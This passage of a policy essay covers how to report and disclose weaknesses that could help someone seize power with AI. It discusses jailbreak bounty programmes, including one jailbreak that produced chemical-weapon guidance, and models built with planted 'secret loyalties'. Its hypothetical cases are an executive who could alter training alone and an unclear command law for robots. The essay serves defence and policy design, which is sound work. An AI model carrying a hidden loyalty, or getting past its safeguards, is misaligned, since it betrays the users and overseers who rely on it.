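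Where a reporting channel exists, it may leave the finder worse off than a software researcher. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements with no end date. Under Anthropic's terms, they may not discuss even repaired flaws without permission. These restrictions remove the pressure that a disclosure deadline puts on an owner. When the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, a finder who has signed one agreement may also not be free to warn the other owners.

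Finders outside these programmes have little recourse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could later help someone sue them. They have no direct evidence of this, but it would be rational for a company's lawyers to advise it.

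Anthropic's channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is more open. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after settling the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak days after its launch. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. So far the tool depends on companies choosing to respond.

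Flaws in AI models often can't be fully repaired, so owners have to keep testing and restrict what a model can do. An army that buys AI should therefore plan for flaws that the developer has missed or only partly fixed, which strengthens the case for buying from several suppliers.

None of these channels is suited to reporting a secret loyalty. They exist for cases where outsiders get past a company's safeguards, but someone inside the company may have planted the loyalty and could also be in charge of the retraining meant to remove it. Even if tests no longer trigger the loyalty afterwards, it may still be there. A customer who finds a secret loyalty should stop using the model and immediately warn other customers, because they can protect themselves by switching the model off.

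## What would a workable procedure for institutions look like?

No organisation today takes confidential reports of weaknesses that could help someone seize power with AI, checks them, and passes them to people who can fix the weaknesses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve existing reporting channels, all of which deal with flaws or incidents in computer systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, many people work on concentrations of power in general, but very few on the kind that AI could bring about. OpenAI has a small new team, Strategic Futures, that studies how a free society should be restructured to protect individual rights as AI advances (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). The team may do useful research, but it wouldn't be a neutral recipient for reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's own rules.

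### A 2024 plan for reporting dangerous AI abilities

The closest thing to a template is the reporting system that O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) after interviewing 66 experts. The system is based loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and covers dual-use capabilities. They use this term for things an AI model can do that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping a beginner make a chemical weapon. Some of these capabilities also help defenders.

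The finders are AI developers, the evaluators they hire, independent researchers and government testers. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, sorts their reports and sends each one to a working group of "defenders", led by the agency that knows the risk best. The Energy Department might lead on nuclear weapons. If no agency fits, the coordinator manages the risk until it finds a better owner. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that an office of 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

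In one of their invented examples, a company discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells the US cybersecurity agency. Officials confirm the finding and inform the National Security Council. The company guards the model more closely, and agencies use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks do little damage.

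Everyone in that chain wants a biological attack to fail, but one of them may be planning a seizure of power. The offices that O'Brien and colleagues considered as hosts for the coordinator belong to the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, whose heads answer to the president. The gravest reports go to the president and the National Security Council. This arrangement makes sense for a biological weapon, but for a weakness in the limits on the president it creates the same conflict of interest as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would.

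Two features are still worth copying. The coordinator collects only the information it needs to send a report to the right people, and someone is responsible for risks that no agency covers, which would include AI-enabled seizure of power. But the coordinator would have to be independent of both the executive and the AI companies. An executive can also easily close a reporting channel that it opened. The 2024 plan built on a presidential order requiring some developers to report test results to the government, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

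### Deciding whether a report describes a real flaw

A coordinator would also need a way to reject bad reports. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) faced this problem in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, which extends disclosure from security flaws to faults such as bias. AI models make mistakes all the time, so a single spam email in an inbox doesn't show that the filter is flawed, but an easy recipe for getting spam past it is worth reporting. A critic's report can look damning without revealing a flaw, and a company can dismiss a valid report with statistics that outsiders can't check. Cattell and Ghosh therefore proposed a process for adjudicating reports and documents that state what each model is for.

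Institutions need a similar way to decide what counts as a vulnerability. A rule is probably flawed if any minister can lawfully sidestep it, but one minister breaking it once doesn't show a flaw. A few lawyers with different politics could judge each report, joined by an engineer when it concerns a technical system. They would decide only whether someone can escape a limit that the rule's defenders rely on. If the lawyers can't agree on that, the dispute is political and should be debated in public.

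Another test, from CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, is what the attacker gains that they didn't already have. Someone whose report assumes full control of a computer has to explain what more the flaw provides. Likewise, a report about a president who already controls the army, the courts and parliament describes a dictatorship, and showing that he could also ignore a particular legal clause adds little.

### Six decisions, in order

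Once a finder has a credible report, the following sequence would settle most of what to do with it.

1. Is the weakness already public? If a court, a parliament or a published article has described it, an embargo protects nothing, and the finder should argue for a repair openly. A gap in a published law may still be secret in practice because nobody has noticed it. One way to check is to give the whole law to several widely available AI models, without a hint, and ask them to look for faults. If any of them names the gap, other people will probably find it soon, so the embargo should be very short. The finder should run these models on their own computer, because a query to an AI company's service could reveal the gap to the company.

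2. Is there an owner, and is it conflicted? The finder lists everyone who could repair the weakness and everyone who could gain by using it. Anyone on both lists is a conflicted owner. If nobody can repair the weakness or work around it, private notice has no purpose.

3. Can anyone repair part of it without legislation? A directive, a contract term or a company rule may take days or weeks, and the embargo should last about as long as that quick repair needs. There is little point in extending it until a statute passes, since the bill will reveal the gap anyway.

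4. Who else should be told? If the owner is conflicted, the report should go to rivals who would lose if someone used the weakness. Software has a precedent for leaving an owner out, because coordinators sometimes decide not to notify a vendor they can't trust to cooperate, according to CERT/CC. Ten recipients form 45 pairs, which is too many for separate conversations, so CERT/CC now invites everyone on a case into one private forum. Among political rivals, a shared forum also lets each one see that the others know.

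5. What can the finder publish now? Usually the class of problem is safe to discuss. "Contracts for military robots should state whose orders take priority" can start a debate without identifying an army whose contract doesn't. But the advice in CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* is "Don't tease", because a skilled person who hears that one feature of a product has a flaw can often find it. A general warning should therefore cover many institutions. The finder could illustrate it with an invented statute, much as Sadler and Sherburn tested AI models on planted faults to avoid using real ones. The Thuringia team chose scenarios over a manual for a similar reason.

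6. What ends the embargo? In software the answer is usually a date. The pace of institutional repair varies too much for one number of days, so it is better to agree in advance on events.

| Event | What to publish, and when |
|---|---|
| A repair takes effect and an outsider has tested it | The full account, except details that would still work elsewhere |
| Someone starts to use the weakness | Immediately, whatever people need to recognise and resist it |
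| The weakness leaks | An explanation the same day |
| Another finder reports it privately | The full account, earlier than planned |
| The owner refuses to act or stops replying | The full account, after a few days' notice to recipients who can use them |
| Someone introduces a bill that reveals it | An explanation the same day |
| An election, a delivery or another date is about to make repair harder | The full account, early enough for someone to act |

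Most of these have a counterpart in CERT/CC's advice. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* counts an owner as unresponsive after two weeks of silence if an agreed publication date has passed, or six weeks after its last reply if nobody set a date. The finder should then send the owner a copy of the report a few days before publishing. An owner with a conflict of interest that hasn't heard of the report should not get this advance notice.

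The recipients might also keep promising progress for years without any of these events happening. They should therefore agree on steps with dates, such as a draft directive within three weeks, and the embargo should end if they miss two deadlines without a good reason. CERT/CC likewise tells finders that they never have to wait indefinitely for an owner who isn't making progress.

### Hypothetical case 1: an executive who can change a model alone

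An engineer at a hypothetical AI company notices that its internal rules require two people to approve any change to a model's training, unless one particular executive orders the change. Whoever wrote the exception probably had emergencies in mind, but it would also let that executive build a secret loyalty into the next model without review.

The company's rules are private, so there is something to keep secret, and the company can change them in a day. The executive may be honest but still has a conflict of interest. The engineer therefore reports the vulnerability to the head of security and the directors responsible for safety, and leaves the executive out for now.

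The directors can delete the exception and require the company to keep a record of every training change that the executive can't alter. They could do both within two weeks. These fixes only cover future changes, so somebody also has to check whether the executive has already used the exception. The head of security should copy the existing records before the executive hears of the report.

If the directors do nothing, the engineer can go to an outside auditor, a regulator or a large customer such as a defence department, which can switch the model off. Meanwhile, a coordinator could publicly recommend that all AI developers require two approvals for training changes, with no exception for rank, because other companies may well have the same gap. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a way to reach those companies, in which coordination centres tag each report, and companies and agencies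 subscribe to the tags that concern them.

The embargo ends when an outsider has tested the new rule. Even if the test isn't finished, the embargo ends before the company starts training its next model, because that is when someone could next use the exception.

The procedure works well here as long as the directors are independent. It stalls if they owe their seats to the executive, or if the old records contain a change that nobody can explain. Repairing the rule won't remove a loyalty already in a model, so the company would then need an investigation, and its customers would need an immediate warning.

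The engineer also takes a personal risk. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing whistleblower protections tend to cover only people who raise an appropriate topic and follow the established steps. An exception that nobody has misused might not qualify as an appropriate topic. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led AI project give technical staff a dissent channel that must resolve their concerns as well as record them. A private company could set up such a channel without waiting for a law.

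A coordinator could pass on the report without the engineer's name, as CERT/CC suggests to people who find flaws in hostile vendors' products. In a small team, the executive may guess the name anyway. That risk matters for the whole scheme because a reporting office has to attract tips before it can process them, as *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) points out. Only three of the twelve channels that Longpre and colleagues compared let people report anonymously.

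### Hypothetical case 2: nobody knows who commands the robots

A legal scholar in an invented country reads its new law on automated forces. One section puts the forces under the defence minister, and another lets the president take charge of defence in an emergency. The law has no rule for whose order counts if the two disagree.

The law is public, but no one has pointed out the conflict. The scholar tries the test with AI models, and one of them finds the conflict on the third attempt. Other people will probably find it too, so a long embargo would be unwise.

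Parliament can amend the statute, and a court could interpret it if somebody brought a case. Almost every politician who could help has a reason not to. The president may like the ambiguity, and the opposition leader may expect to like it after the next election. The scholar sends the report to senior members of the defence committee from both sides on the same day.

The defence ministry can make part of the repair alone by directing that the robots stay under their existing commanders until the minister and the president agree in writing. The supplier can test how robots in service react to contradictory orders. Both steps might be finished in six weeks. The test results are the only details that need to stay secret for long. The directive is a stopgap, and it could paralyse the force if the minister and the president disagree during an invasion.

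Publishing only the class of problem is less useful here than it was for the AI company. A warning that parliament should check who commands automated forces in an emergency would reveal which law to examine, and a good lawyer could find the conflict in an afternoon. A vaguer warning about emergency laws in general would hide the conflict better but give parliament less reason to act quickly.

The embargo should end when the directive takes effect, or earlier if someone introduces a bill or an emergency looks likely. Disclosure should not wait for an emergency, because a public argument over who commands the robots could then divide the army. So after about six weeks the scholar publishes the legal conflict and leaves out the test results.

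After that, the procedure can do little more. If the president's party has a majority and likes the law as it is, the scholar has to persuade voters, like any other critic. Publication is still likely to be safer under the inequality given earlier, if it speeds up the repair at all, because the president's own lawyers could have found the gap with the same AI models.

### Would the coordinator hold a dangerous list?

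A coordinator that did its job well would build up a list of unfixed vulnerabilities that could be used to take over companies, armies and states. Spies and anyone planning a coup would want that list.

CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* illustrates the risk of leaks by giving each participant a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking. If each person in a 15-person office had that chance of leaking the list of open reports in any one year, the list would have about a 1.5% chance of leaking each year and a 14% chance over ten years. The real figures could be much higher, since these leave out hackers. One leak could also expose every open report, whereas a leak from an ordinary embargo exposes a single flaw.

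The first decision in the procedure keeps the coordinator's list short, because many of the most dangerous institutional weaknesses are already public and don't need to be on it. The coordinator can also delete the details of each weakness once someone has repaired it. For the most sensitive weaknesses, such as orders that make a robot in service misbehave, the coordinator shouldn't hold the details. It could record who has them and when the next step is due, while the finder sends them straight to the people making the repair. The tool that Longpre and colleagues built already lets people write a structured report and download it without storing a copy.

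Several coordinators would be safer than one. CERT/CC admits that its case platform is a single point of failure and is working on a protocol that would let independent organisations exchange cases directly. If five coordinators each held a fifth of the reports, a thief who broke into one would get only that fifth, though there would be more places to break into. The Pentagon seized and shredded Bruce Blair's study, and placing one coordinator abroad would protect its files from the same treatment. But another country's spies could reach those files more easily, so a coordinator abroad should hold as few details as possible.

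These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. A leak of the list would give attackers little help if they could easily find the weaknesses themselves, but when the weaknesses are rare and hard to find, the finder has more reason to keep the details away from any central office.

### What gives the coordinator the right to decide?

An unelected coordinator would decide when citizens learned of a weakness in their own constitution and which politicians heard about it first. Customers who dislike how a software company handles flaws can at least switch to another product.

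This is a good reason to give the coordinator very little power. It could confirm that a limit has a gap, choose recipients under published rules and set the date of public disclosure. It should have no say over whether a president ought to have emergency powers, and should not set parliament a deadline for changing the law. CERT/CC also cannot make vendors fix anything, and relies on persuasion and publication.

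Parliament could give the coordinator democratic backing by creating it in law, with the government and the opposition each choosing half of its members, but a later majority could abolish it, most likely when the country needed it most. A private coordinator with several funders would be harder to abolish, but its funders may have political aims, and officials would have less reason to listen. Even CERT/CC isn't fully independent, since it belongs to a research institute that the US Defense Department sponsors. It would probably be best to have both a public and a private coordinator and let the finder choose.

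Short embargoes address more of the objection than any rule for appointing the coordinator. Keeping a constitutional gap secret for six weeks while a ministry prepares a temporary fix gives citizens much less to complain about than keeping it secret for three years.

### Could private reporting become a reason never to publish?

Experience with software justifies this worry. When vendors chose the publication date, some flaws were never fixed, and several AI companies still require people who report jailbreaks to stay silent indefinitely. A coordinator would also have reasons to wait. O'Brien and colleagues want AI companies and government agencies to trust their coordinator, and it could lose that trust by publishing against their wishes. If someone used a weakness after the coordinator published it, people would blame the coordinator, but few would notice a report it never published.

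The best protection is for finders to keep the right to publish. CERT/CC advises vendors not to use non-disclosure agreements for vulnerability reports, and a coordinator for institutions should never ask for one. At each review, the embargo should lapse unless a recipient explains what work is under way and why publication would endanger it.

The coordinator can also publish how many reports it holds, how old they are and how many have missed an agreed step. Citizens would then know if it had kept a weakness secret for three years, though not which one, and legislators could ask why.

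Officials and soldiers bound by secrecy law have no right to publish, so someone else needs the power to end the embargo on their reports. An opposition member of the defence committee is a good candidate in countries where the law protects what legislators say in parliament.
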